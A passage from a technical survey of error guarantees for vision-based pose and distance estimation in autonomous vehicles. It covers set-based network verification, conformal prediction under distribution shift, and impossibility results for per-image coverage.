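*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) extends this calculation to all six numbers of a camera's pose. Its pose estimator applies the set calculations of network verification to the camera's geometry and contains no trained network. The software does most of the preparation before the drive, dividing the possible poses into boxes and computing, for each box, every pixel that the target could light up from any pose in it.

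This step also needs relaxations, because rotations involve sines and cosines. For example, when an angle θ is between 30° and 90°, its sine differs from the line 0.4851θ + 0.2981 (θ in radians) by at most 0.0602. The software carries the line and the error margin forward, much as a verifier does for a ReLU. It also keeps each corner of the target linked to the same six unknowns, so a constraint on one corner narrows the possible positions of the others.

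The software computes the bound separately for each image while the camera runs. It first discards every box whose precomputed pixels do not cover the target. It then uses the lit pixels near each corner to rule out more of the remaining poses. If the assumptions hold, the true pose is among those left.

In a simulated landing with 200 × 200 images, the software located a camera from the number 30 painted on a runway. Preparing 5,979 boxes took 1.9 hours, and each image then took 2.8 s on average. The result contained the true pose in all 100 trials. Ladner and colleagues also used an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness, to record 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign from between 0.5 m and 1.5 m away. A motion-capture system measured the true poses, and again every result contained the true pose. Each image took 3.39 s on a laptop processor, or 2.14 s after basic noise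 removal. A vehicle at 20 m/s travels 43 m in 2.14 s.

After noise removal, the remaining poses filled an average of 1.2 percent of the volume of the search region, which makes the results look tighter than they are. The region has six dimensions, so if the set had shrunk equally in all of them, it would still span 48 percent of each range, or about half a metre of the one-metre range for distance to the sign. The actual set may be much narrower in distance and wider in some other direction, but its volume doesn't show whether it is.

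The guarantee also assumes that noise makes at most 1 percent of the pixels wrong, a limit that Ladner and colleagues chose empirically, and that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edges. Rain, dirt or a partly hidden sign could break either assumption.

### One error bound for every image

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) compute the bound entirely before the drive. They write the camera's geometry as a network with fixed weights that turns a pose into an image. For the runway markings, its largest layer has 47 million units. This network generates the images for training and testing a second, ordinary network that estimates the pose. The second network, which runs on the vehicle, has four convolutional and three fully connected layers.

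Their bound on its error is

(η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

where ε is the largest error on a grid of test poses, η is the spacing of the grid, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. The idea is that every pose lies close to a tested one, so its image and its estimate cannot be very different either.

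For the slow-vehicle sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses, 50 mm and 5° apart. The largest error was 375 mm, and the formula gave a bound of 434 mm and 21.8°. This bound applies to every image, however distant or faint the sign is. Because the bound is fixed, the vehicle has very little to compute. In the version for scenes with other objects, the network processes 27 filtered copies of each image in 4.2 ms on a desktop graphics card, excluding the time needed to filter the image and check that the target is present.

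The bound for the runway markings is too wide to be useful. It is 2.03 m and 31.5° for a scaled-down marking between 1.2 m and 4 m from the camera. A program that ignored the image and always returned the middle of the search region would never be wrong by more than 1.64 m and 20°, if position error means straight-line distance and the three angles combine in the same way. The sign's bound is more informative, since the same method could be wrong by 0.82 m and 45° there.

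The proof also has a gap. Each pixel in these images is either on or off, so an arbitrarily small movement can switch it. A function that jumps like this has no finite L₁, but Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1. They also set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, although they acknowledge that poses closer together than the pixels can resolve must produce the same image.

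The simulated tests could not expose an error in either number, because they used poses from the same grid that supplied ε. The 434 mm is therefore an estimate of the worst error, and a controller should not treat it as proven. Testing poses between the grid points would be more convincing.

For typical poses of the sign, the network was less accurate than IPPE, a standard geometric solver, with a median position error of 57 mm against 4 mm. But IPPE gave a usable answer for only 86 percent of the poses, and its rotation error reached 79°, compared with a maximum of 11.5° for the network. The sign looks the same after a turn of 120°, so a solver can choose the wrong orientation. The network avoids this mistake because the engineers excluded the other orientations from the search region. The bound would not apply if a vehicle encountered the sign in one of those orientations.

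The real-world test used 1,320 event-camera frames of the runway markings with other objects in view. Santa Cruz and colleagues show 12 of these frames with their errors, all within the certified bounds. The search region was only 20 cm deep, and the method's filters can remove other objects only if those objects are far enough from the target in the image. If too much of another object gets through the filters, the guarantee no longer holds.

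### From pixels to steering

Some networks turn an image directly into a steering command without estimating a distance whose error could be bounded, so a verifier bounds the command or the vehicle's motion instead. Estornell and colleagues do this for scenes in which several objects move independently. An engineer first separates the scene into parts, such as the cart and the pole in a balancing task. For a range of positions, the software finds linear bounds on each pixel of each part, then combines them into bounds on the whole image. CROWN uses these to bound the controller's possible commands, and a model of the motion converts those commands into possible next states.

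The controllers had six fully connected layers and received colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. On a desktop with a high-end graphics card, bounding the images for one step took from 0.12 s for a small picture of a pendulum to 26 s for a full-size picture of a two-part arm. The enclosures remained useful for several steps but became looser with each one, and they tended to be looser for larger images.

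All of this happens before deployment. The calculation starts from a known range of true states, which a vehicle's software does not have. The tests used three standard simulated tasks with no real camera. To do the calculation for a road, an engineer would also need to know in advance which objects can appear and how each can move.

Ghalan and colleagues look at weather and light, which are hard to describe with geometry. In the driving simulator CARLA, they rendered pairs of images from the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every image in between as a blend:

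image(s) = clear + s · (disturbed − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier now has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels, so splitting the input range takes little computation. Sixteen pieces were enough, whereas with four, one of the bounds was 7 percent above the limit. A more elaborate version of CROWN took far longer and improved the bounds very little. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each calculation was done off the vehicle and took a few minutes on one graphics card.

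Ghalan and colleagues certify a network if its steering, averaged over the route, cannot differ by more than 0.84° from its steering in clear conditions. The strength s may differ at every point on the route. The 0.84° limit comes from the width of the lane. At 20 mph (about 9 m/s), a constant steering error of that size would carry the car across the 0.67 m of free space beside it in 1.85 s.

On a highway, the verdict agreed with the simulated drives in all six tests with fog, night or low sun. That is encouraging, but the 1.85 s came from highway laps in which cars began to leave their lane, so some of the agreement was built in. The researchers then used the same value on an arterial road, where the picture was less clear. In this table, a steering difference of 1 is exactly at the limit:

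| Network and condition | Driven at full strength | Difference at full strength | Worst at any single strength | Worst if strength varies along the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01 | Not needed |
| Trained on clear images, low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87 | Not needed |
| Trained on all conditions, fog | Stayed in lane | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.18 |
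| Trained on all conditions, night | Stayed in lane | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.21 |

In the first two rows, the cars left the lane at full strength, where the difference was within the limit. This suggests that staying within the limit is not enough to keep the car in its lane. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, because the difference exceeds the limit only at an intermediate strength, but the intermediate images cannot explain drives at full strength.

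Averaging may be part of the reason, since a network that steers too far left for half the route and too far right for the other half can have an average difference of zero. The clear-weather steering used as the reference may also be wrong.

In the last two rows, by contrast, the verifier did not certify networks that drove well, because it found a sequence of strengths that would push the average over the limit. No simulated lap contained such a sequence. But real fog can be patchy, so the failed certification for fog may be a useful warning.

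The proof covers blends of rendered images at 133 points on the arterial route, about 14 m apart. It does not cover the frames between those points, or the view from a car that has already drifted sideways. A half-strength blend also differs slightly from an image of thinner fog, because real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Within these limits, the proof covers far more combinations than anyone could test by driving, but it does not show whether the network is steering correctly for the image that the camera has just taken.

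## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Network verification needs a description of every input the network might receive, and no one has one for most roads. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled images, whose true values are known. Engineers measure the network's error on each image and use those errors to turn its next output into a set of values. The set contains the true value with a chosen probability, however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors on the labelled images lead to larger sets.

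### The rank argument

In the usual version, split conformal prediction, the engineer sets aside some labelled images that are not used in training. For each of these calibration images, the engineer computes a score that is higher when the output is worse. For a distance estimate, the score can be the error |d̂ − d*|.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the engineer accepts a miss rate of 10 percent. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.4 m, an estimate of 24 m becomes the interval from 22.6 m to 25.4 m.

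This works because the new image can be treated as the hundredth. Its score is unknown, but if nothing distinguishes the image from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The rank is therefore 90 or lower with probability 90/100. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores lie below the new score, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them. For n calibration images and a miss rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

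The argument requires only that the 100 images be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent images from the same source are exchangeable. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

### From keypoints to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied this method to the keypoint pipeline. Their network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, from which the software reads the most likely pixel and a confidence. The score of an image is

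max over k of pₖ‖yₖ − qₖ‖

where yₖ is the true position of keypoint k in the image, qₖ the most likely pixel and pₖ the confidence. The score is highest when the network is confidently wrong.

If the threshold is 4 pixels, a keypoint with a confidence of 0.5 gets a disk with a radius of 4/0.5 = 8 pixels, and one with a confidence of 0.1 gets a disk with a radius of 40 pixels. The confidences don't have to be true probabilities. Doubling all of them would double the threshold too, and every disk would stay the same size. Because the score uses the worst keypoint in each image, all the true keypoints lie inside their disks at once with 90 percent probability.

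One badly placed keypoint can therefore give an image a high score even if the others are perfect. Truncated least squares dealt with a similar problem by limiting the effect of large errors, but Yang and Pavone prove that applying any increasing function to each keypoint's score leaves the disks unchanged, because only the order of the scores matters and an increasing function preserves it.

The next step converts the disks into the set of poses that project every keypoint of the 3D model into its disk. The true pose is in this set exactly when the true keypoints lie in their disks, so the set contains the true pose with the same 90 percent probability. Multiplying each disk condition by the squared depth of its keypoint removes the division in the camera projection and leaves a quadratic inequality, which suits semidefinite relaxation.

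A small error in pixels can mean a large error in metres. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 533 pixels looks squarely at the back of a car whose tail lights are 1.5 m apart. The lights appear about 800/Z pixels apart at a distance of Z metres, or 33 pixels at 24 m. If each light can be anywhere in a disk with a radius of 8 pixels, the true gap is between 17 and 49 pixels, and the car is between 16 m and 46 m away. The radius would have to be less than about 1.5 pixels to show that the car is beyond the 22 m braking threshold.

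### A worst-case error with a probability attached

A planner usually needs a single pose as well as the set. Yang and Pavone's software picks three keypoints at random, draws a point from each keypoint's disk, solves for the poses that fit those three points, and keeps the ones that belong to the set. A thousand trials typically yield about 100 poses, which the software averages in less than a second.

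The software then looks for the pose in the set farthest from this average. This problem is not convex, so the software solves a semidefinite relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the greatest distance because this is a maximisation.

The relaxation proves that no pose in the set is farther from the estimate than this bound, and the calibration data give the probability that the set contains the true pose. Together they bound the real error in rotation or position, which the optimality certificates described earlier could not do without further assumptions. A loose relaxation is also less harmful here, because it widens the bound without invalidating it.

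Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD Occlusion, a dataset of 1,214 images of eight objects on a table. They calibrated on 200 of the images and tested on all 1,214, including those 200. Coverage was generally within 5 percentage points of the 90 and 60 percent targets. Whenever the set contained the true pose, the actual error was within the bound, as the theory requires.

The bounds were reasonably tight for most images, but some allowed a rotation error of 180°, the largest possible. Yang and Pavone traced these mainly to an egg box whose symmetry had probably led people to label its orientation inconsistently. Its disks were about ten times larger than those of the other objects. They regard this as an advantage because the large uncertainty alerts the user. However, conformal prediction covers the labels, so it covers the truth only if the labels are right. An error that affects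 every label in the same way, such as one caused by a badly aligned reference sensor, would not make the sets larger.

Computing the bounds took about 8 s per image on a workstation, and a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 160 m in that time. A smaller relaxation took 0.1 s, but its bound on the rotation error at 90 percent coverage was never below 100°.

### Ellipsoids instead of spheres

Yang and Pavone bound the position with a sphere. A single camera measures direction much better than distance, so a sphere large enough to cover the error in distance is far too wide sideways. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2026) replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid, using a method called SLUE.

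SLUE writes a pose as a vector x and expresses the keypoint limits as x′Aᵢx ≤ 0, the rules for rotations as x′Qⱼx = 0, and the ellipsoid as x′Wx ≤ 0. The solver looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and μⱼ such that

ΣλᵢAᵢ + ΣμⱼQⱼ − W

is positive semidefinite. For any pose that meets the keypoint limits, the first sum contributes at most zero and the second exactly zero, so x′Wx cannot be positive and the pose lies inside the ellipsoid. The solver chooses the multipliers and the ellipsoid together to make the volume small. Larger relaxations give smaller ellipsoids. In footage of a remote-controlled car filmed from a drone, the median volume for the position fell from 0.154 m³ with the first-order relaxation to 0.0097 m³ with the second-order one.

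First-order SLUE took 39 ms on one processor thread, less than the 49 ms needed to detect the keypoints. The second-order version took 548 ms, compared with 3.7 s for Yang and Pavone's second-order bounds in the same comparison. The first-order version could therefore keep up with a camera that delivers ten frames a second, at least on the computer used in the test.

The coverage results are less reassuring. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately, so the 10 percent miss rate applies to each one. With ten keypoints, the guaranteed probability that all of them are covered is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. This is the measured coverage for a 10 percent miss rate:

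| Images | Single keypoints | Set of poses | First-order ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone footage of the car | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| LineMOD Occlusion | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| YCB-Video, household objects | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |

The ellipsoid's coverage is close to 90 percent only because it is much larger than the set it encloses, and Shaikewitz and colleagues call the match a coincidence. A tighter ellipsoid would probably cover fewer true poses, so the second-order version loses some coverage by reducing the volume. Yang and Pavone's maximum score avoids this problem. SLUE could also use limits calibrated this way, but its ellipsoids would be larger.

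Calibrating the distance directly, as in the example with 99 images, gives a valid interval with almost no computation, but the interval has the same width for every image. The set of poses becomes wider for a distant car, because one pixel corresponds to more metres at that range.

### Ninety percent of which images

The 90 percent coverage is an average over all the images the vehicle might meet. If a tenth of them show night scenes, coverage of 95 percent by day and 45 percent at night still averages 90 percent. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, but each group then needs enough images, and the guarantee is still an average within each group. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact coverage for each individual input is generally unattainable without assumptions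 about the distribution.

The 90 percent is also an average over calibration sets, but a vehicle uses only one. With 99 images, the coverage for a particular set follows a beta distribution with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It has only a 54 percent chance of reaching 90 percent. Long and colleagues therefore discuss a two-level guarantee, which specifies both a coverage level and the confidence that the chosen calibration set achieves it. For 99 images, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives more than 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least 90 percent.

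Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration set is a single video, because successive frames are correlated. An hour of driving at ten frames a second yields 36,000 frames, but they may show only one town in one kind of weather. LineMOD Occlusion avoids the problem of successive frames because its creators divided the possible viewing directions into equal pieces and took at most one image from each.

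A random split can hide the problem. Shaikewitz and colleagues drew 200 calibration frames at random from the drone video and tested on the rest. A randomly chosen test frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, so the 90.9 percent coverage of single keypoints is a fair result for that video, but it may not carry over to a new one. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which calibrates 3D object detectors on the driving dataset nuScenes, uses the first 40 percent of the validation data for calibration and the rest for testing, which keeps most neighbouring frames on the same side of the split.

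### How many calibration images a small miss rate needs

The threshold is one of the calibration scores, so the number of images limits how small the miss rate can be. With 99 images, the smallest possible rate is 1 percent, and the threshold is then the highest score. For a lower rate, the threshold would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist, so the only valid set contains every possible value.

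In general, guaranteeing a miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration images. A rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 images. About three million are needed for 95 percent confidence that the chosen set achieves this rate. At ten frames a second, a vehicle with this miss rate would still have one miss every 28 hours on average.

These images should also be close to independent. If a vehicle meets a new enough scene once a minute, collecting a million images takes almost 17,000 hours of driving, and someone has to measure the true values in each.

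Fitting a probability distribution to the errors requires far less data. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks to a trained keypoint detector to predict the spread of each keypoint's error, and uses the results to locate an aircraft from runway keypoints during landing. The software can describe the spread with a Gaussian distribution, which suits standard sensor fusion, or a Student-t distribution, which allows more large errors and fitted the observed ones better.

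A fitted distribution can provide a one-in-a-million bound from a few thousand images, but the bound depends on assumptions about errors so rare that the data may contain none. Suppose two distributions both put 90 percent of errors within a radius of 8 pixels. One error in a million exceeds 20 pixels if the distribution is Gaussian, but about 420 pixels if it is a Student-t with three degrees of freedom.

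Even at ordinary coverage levels, assuming the wrong distribution can make a region's actual coverage far from its stated coverage. Shaikewitz and colleagues tested a common Gaussian approximation for the pose. Its 90 percent region contained the true pose in 93 percent of the LineMOD images but only 21 percent of the drone images.

### Results on driving data

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the boxes that detectors draw around objects in images. A box has four coordinates, so for 90 percent coverage of the whole box, the paper allows each coordinate a miss rate of 2.5 percent. The chance of missing at least one coordinate is then at most 10 percent, however the errors are related.

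The simplest version uses the same margin in pixels for every box. A scaled version divides each calibration error by the uncertainty that the network predicts for that box, then multiplies the threshold by the predicted uncertainty of the new box. Margins are therefore wider for boxes with higher predicted uncertainty. On the driving datasets KITTI, BDD and CODA, scaling raised the overlap between boxes by up to 19 percent without reducing coverage. Both versions limit the error in pixels, not metres, and only for objects that the network detects.

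*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on nuScenes in which coverage rose when conditions changed. The test concerned predictions of where road users will go. The calibration data came from slow traffic, where coverage was 89.7 percent, and in fast traffic coverage rose to 99.8 percent. The paper attributes the rise to fast vehicles following straighter paths, which are easier to predict, and concludes that coverage never falls below the target when the speed changes. The experiment doesn't support that general conclusion, because it tested only a change from harder cases to easier ones. Calibrating in fast traffic and testing in slow traffic would probably have reduced coverage.

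### Synthetic calibration and real images

The most detailed test of conformal pose estimation under distribution shift involves a spacecraft. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses Yang and Pavone's disks and pose sets unchanged. Images taken in orbit are very hard to label, so engineers train and calibrate on computer-generated ones. Developers of autonomous vehicles can label real images, but they face the same difficulty with conditions they have rarely recorded.

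The dataset, SPEED+, contains 59,960 synthetic images of a satellite with 11 keypoints and two sets of real photographs of a model satellite in a laboratory. The 6,740 Lightbox images have soft light like that reflected from Earth, while the 2,791 Sunlamp images have direct light, causing glare and strong reflections. Chenni and colleagues trained the network only on synthetic images and tested it on all the real ones.

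In each test, the set of poses may contain the true pose, contain only wrong poses, or be empty. If it is empty, no pose fits all the disks, and the user knows that the estimate is unreliable. A set with only wrong poses is a silent failure.

Chenni and colleagues first calibrated on synthetic images. They then trained two image-translation networks, CycleGAN and DUNIT, to make synthetic images look like the real ones, and calibrated on the translated images. Translation changes the lighting and texture but should leave the spacecraft in the same place, so the original labels remain valid. This table gives the percentages of covered images and silent failures for each kind of calibration. The remaining images had empty sets.

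| Test images | Miss rate | Covered, synthetic | Covered, CycleGAN | Covered, DUNIT | Silent failures, synthetic | Silent failures, CycleGAN | Silent failures, DUNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 0.1 | 80.4 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Lightbox | 0.2 | 31.2 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 41.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Lightbox | 0.3 | 10.4 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 43.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Sunlamp | 0.1 | 66.0 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 18.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
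| Sunlamp | 0.2 | 10.6 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Sunlamp | 0.3 | 1.5 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 26.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Calibrating on synthetic images left coverage below the target in every row of the table. The highest silent failure rate, 43.5 percent, occurred at a miss rate of 0.3, which few engineers would choose for a safety function. At a miss rate of 0.1, 8.0 percent of Lightbox images and 18.1 percent of Sunlamp images still failed silently. Calibrating on translated images reduced silent failures to at most 3.3 percent and raised coverage above the target for every miss rate in the table.

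At a miss rate of 0.05, the results were reversed. Synthetic calibration reached 96.6 percent on Lightbox and 96.8 percent on Sunlamp, while CycleGAN calibration fell slightly short of the 95 percent target, at 94.5 and 93.7 percent. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the network fails so badly on a small fraction of real images that the scores for those images exceed every threshold considered. A vehicle would need much lower miss rates, which depend on these images.

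The higher coverage also required much larger disks. On two example images at a miss rate of 0.1, the median radius was about 11 pixels with synthetic calibration and between 86 and 111 pixels with CycleGAN. As a result, the median position error of the average pose on Lightbox rose from 2.6 cm to 11.8 cm.

Chenni and colleagues explain what translation has to achieve with the inequality

coverage ≥ 1 − α − D

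where D is the total variation distance between the scores on calibration images and on real images, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. The translated images don't need to look real to a person, as long as the network makes errors of similar size on them. But measuring D requires labelled real images, so the inequality gives no guarantee in orbit. For Sunlamp, synthetic calibration achieved 1.5 percent coverage instead of 70 percent, which puts D at about 0.685 or more.

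The test conditions were also favourable. The translation networks learned from the same real images that Chenni and colleagues used for testing, although without their labels. A vehicle meeting an unfamiliar kind of glare would not have this advantage. The study used only one keypoint network and one spacecraft model, and Chenni and colleagues say its coverage results are empirical and do not guarantee coverage for other targets or lighting.

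### Methods for distribution shift

Several conformal methods allow the calibration data to differ from the data in use, but each adds an assumption:

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by similarity | Gives more weight to calibration images that resemble those in use | Correct weights, and an unchanged relation between image and truth |
| Weighting by age | Gives more weight to recent scores | Gradual change, and recent labels |
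| Adaptive | Adjusts the miss rate after each prediction | That the software learns whether each set contained the truth |
| Robust | Raises the threshold to allow for the worst permitted shift | A known limit on the shift |
| Pseudo-labels | Calibrates on new images labelled by the network | A limited change in the appearance of each class |
| Translated images | Makes calibration images look like those in use | Errors of similar size on translated and real images |

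As an example of weighting by similarity, suppose that 10 of 100 calibration images show night scenes, but the vehicle does half its driving at night. Each night image then gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 5/9. Because ten images account for half the total weight, the weighted set is only about as informative as 36 equally weighted images, by a common rule of thumb. If the set contains no images of snow, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

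*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states the other condition, that only the mix of inputs may change while the relation between an input and its true value stays the same. A camera that has tilted slightly on its mount violates this, because the same image now corresponds to a different distance. The paper also describes weighting scores by age when the distribution drifts gradually in unknown ways. This requires a supply of recent scores, and computing a score requires the true value.

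Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift. If the target miss rate is 0.1, it updates the rate used for the next threshold by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − mₜ)

where mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009 and makes the next set larger, while a success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run average close to one miss in ten. The misses can still cluster in the first minutes of fog.

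The method suits predictions of movement, because the vehicle can observe a few seconds later where the other car went. It is harder to use for estimates of another car's distance, because no later measurement establishes what the distance was. A closer view may allow a better estimate of the earlier distance, but it would come from the same perception software.

Pseudo-labels avoid the need for true values. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, let a classifier label the new images itself. They derive a lower bound on coverage from the classifier's error on the original data and the size of the shift. In their experiments, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The test images were handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, which are much simpler than traffic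 scenes.

In robust methods, the engineer sets a limit on the distribution shift. If the total variation distance is at most 0.05, calibrating for 95 percent coverage guarantees 90 percent in use. For a shift as large as the one between synthetic and Sunlamp images, guaranteeing 90 percent would require calibrating for more than 100 percent coverage, so no finite threshold would work.

Total variation treats a small change in a score like a large one, which can make it too strict. Long and colleagues therefore also use the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move a little and a small share of scores to move by any amount. The engineer sets the threshold at a higher-ranked score to allow for the large movements, and adds a margin to allow for the small ones. Setting the limit remains difficult, because checking it requires labelled data from the new conditions, and an engineer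 with enough of those data could recalibrate instead.

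## What has been proved impossible, and under which assumptions

A calibration done in one kind of weather can be trusted in another only with labels from the new weather or assumptions about it. For several guarantees, no method can work without such labels or assumptions. Each of these impossibility results holds only under stated conditions, so another sensor or an extra assumption can make the guarantee possible.

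### Two scenes with the same sensor input

Suppose a boulder 0.6 m high lies on the road 12 m ahead, and a parked lorry blocks the lane at 40 m. A second scene has the same lorry, but the boulder is replaced by a painting of it on the road, stretched to look right from the vehicle's camera. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, the painting runs from 12 m to 20 m ahead. With matching colours and shadows, both scenes give the same image, although the nearest obstacle is 12 m away in the first and 40 m away in the second.

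In general, if two scenes produce the same input x and their true values z₁ and z₂ are a distance D apart, every estimator is wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. The proof takes one line. The estimator returns the same value g(x) both times, and by the triangle inequality

|g(x) − z₁| + |g(x) − z₂| ≥ D

so the two errors cannot both be smaller than D/2. Here D is 28 m. An estimate of 26 m is wrong by 14 m in both scenes, and any other estimate is worse in one of them. Adding randomness to the estimator doesn't help, because the average errors still add up to at least D.

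A monitor that receives only this image has the same problem. If the network returns 12 m, the estimate is correct for the boulder but 28 m too short for the painting. The monitor must give the same output in both scenes, so it either raises a false alarm at the boulder or misses the error at the painting. At 10 m/s, the emergency braking rule described earlier stops the vehicle for a stationary obstacle closer than 28.7 m. A vehicle that acts on 12 m therefore brakes unnecessarily for the painting, and one that acts on 40 m hits the boulder.

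Real images contain noise and never match exactly, but this weakens the result only gradually. If the total variation distance between the distributions of inputs from the two scenes is V, then in at least one scene the chance of an error of D/2 or more is at least (1 − V)/2. With V = 0.2, that chance is at least 40 percent.

The argument also limits how much anyone could improve on Talak and colleagues' shape checks, which certify an error no larger than the diameter of the set of outputs that could have produced the data. No estimator can guarantee an error below half that diameter, so a better estimator could at most halve the bound.

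Software can distinguish the painting from a real boulder if it gets different input. After the vehicle has moved 2 m, a camera with a focal length of 533 pixels records the top of the painting almost 4 pixels higher than the top of the boulder. At 10 m/s the vehicle covers that distance in 0.2 s, but the software has to assume that the road is flat. A lidar separates the scenes at once, because paint returns points at road level. But each new sensor leaves other pairs of scenes that it cannot separate. A closed cardboard box looks the same to a camera and a lidar whether it is empty or full of bricks.

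Knowing how common each scene is also helps, but only on average. If one such image in 10,000 shows a painting, an answer of 12 m is right 99.99 percent of the time. That rate applies to a population of images, as conformal coverage does, and the error at the painting is still 28 m.

### Coverage for every single image

Conformal prediction achieves its chosen coverage on average over images. A planner would prefer coverage for the image it has just received:

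P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution and almost every x

where X is the image, Y the true value and C(X) the set that the software returns. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that this requirement makes the sets useless. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result as follows: any method that meets the requirement returns sets of infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of its own.

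To see why, take an image and a group of images very similar to it, so rare that the n calibration images almost certainly include none of them. Suppose the true distance within this group is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and L. Changing the distances in this group almost certainly leaves the calibration data unchanged, so the method returns the same set. But that set must cover a fraction 1 − α of the range from 0 to L, so its expected length is at least about (1 − α)L. Since the method has to work for every distribution, L can be as large as we like, and no finite expected length is enough.

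If the engineer knows that all distances lie between 0 and 200 m, the same argument gives an expected length of at least 180 m for 90 percent coverage. A program can achieve this without using the image, by returning "0 to 200 m" nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise.

The theorem excludes inputs that individually have positive probability. Digital images technically qualify for this exception because there are finitely many of them. The exception is of little use in practice, since a calibration set hardly ever contains the exact image the camera records next.

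Barber and colleagues therefore asked for less. They required coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. One simple solution is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ, because even if every miss falls in a group of size δ, the miss rate there is only α. For 95 percent coverage in every group of at least 10 percent, the overall coverage must then be 99.5 percent. They proved that essentially nothing does better. If single inputs have zero probability, the expected length is at least the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of

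(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ)

where L(q) is the shortest average length that achieves coverage q when the distribution is known. Setting c = 1 gives the simple solution, and smaller values correspond to returning an empty set some of the time.

The simple way to guarantee 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up a thousandth of a vehicle's frames is to require 99.99 percent coverage overall, which takes at least 9,999 calibration images.

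The requirement is so strict because it includes groups that no engineer would name, such as the frames on which the network fails. The problem is manageable with a fixed list of groups. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group and, for each new image, use the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. A rainy night scene would get the larger of the night and rain thresholds.

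How long the list can be depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of images that the groups can divide in every possible way. Suppose the engineer wants coverage within every neighbourhood of similar images, and measures similarity pixel by pixel. For an 84 × 28 colour image, which has 7,056 colour values, the VC dimension is 7,057. With at most 3,527 labelled images, a slightly stronger version of this requirement is then no easier than covering all groups. Near-optimal sets would require about 20 million calibration images, assuming that an unspecified constant in the theorem is 1. If similarity depends only on speed and brightness, the VC dimension falls to 3 and the same formula gives fewer than 2,000 images.

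Later work adds assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to coverage for each input if the scores follow a mixture distribution. The same paper lists similar impossibility proofs for the conditional mean and median, so estimating the average distance instead of a range doesn't avoid the problem.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

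A vehicle could stop relying on its calibration whenever an image differs from the training data. This requires an out-of-distribution detector, which labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar but is trained only on familiar inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every case under consideration.

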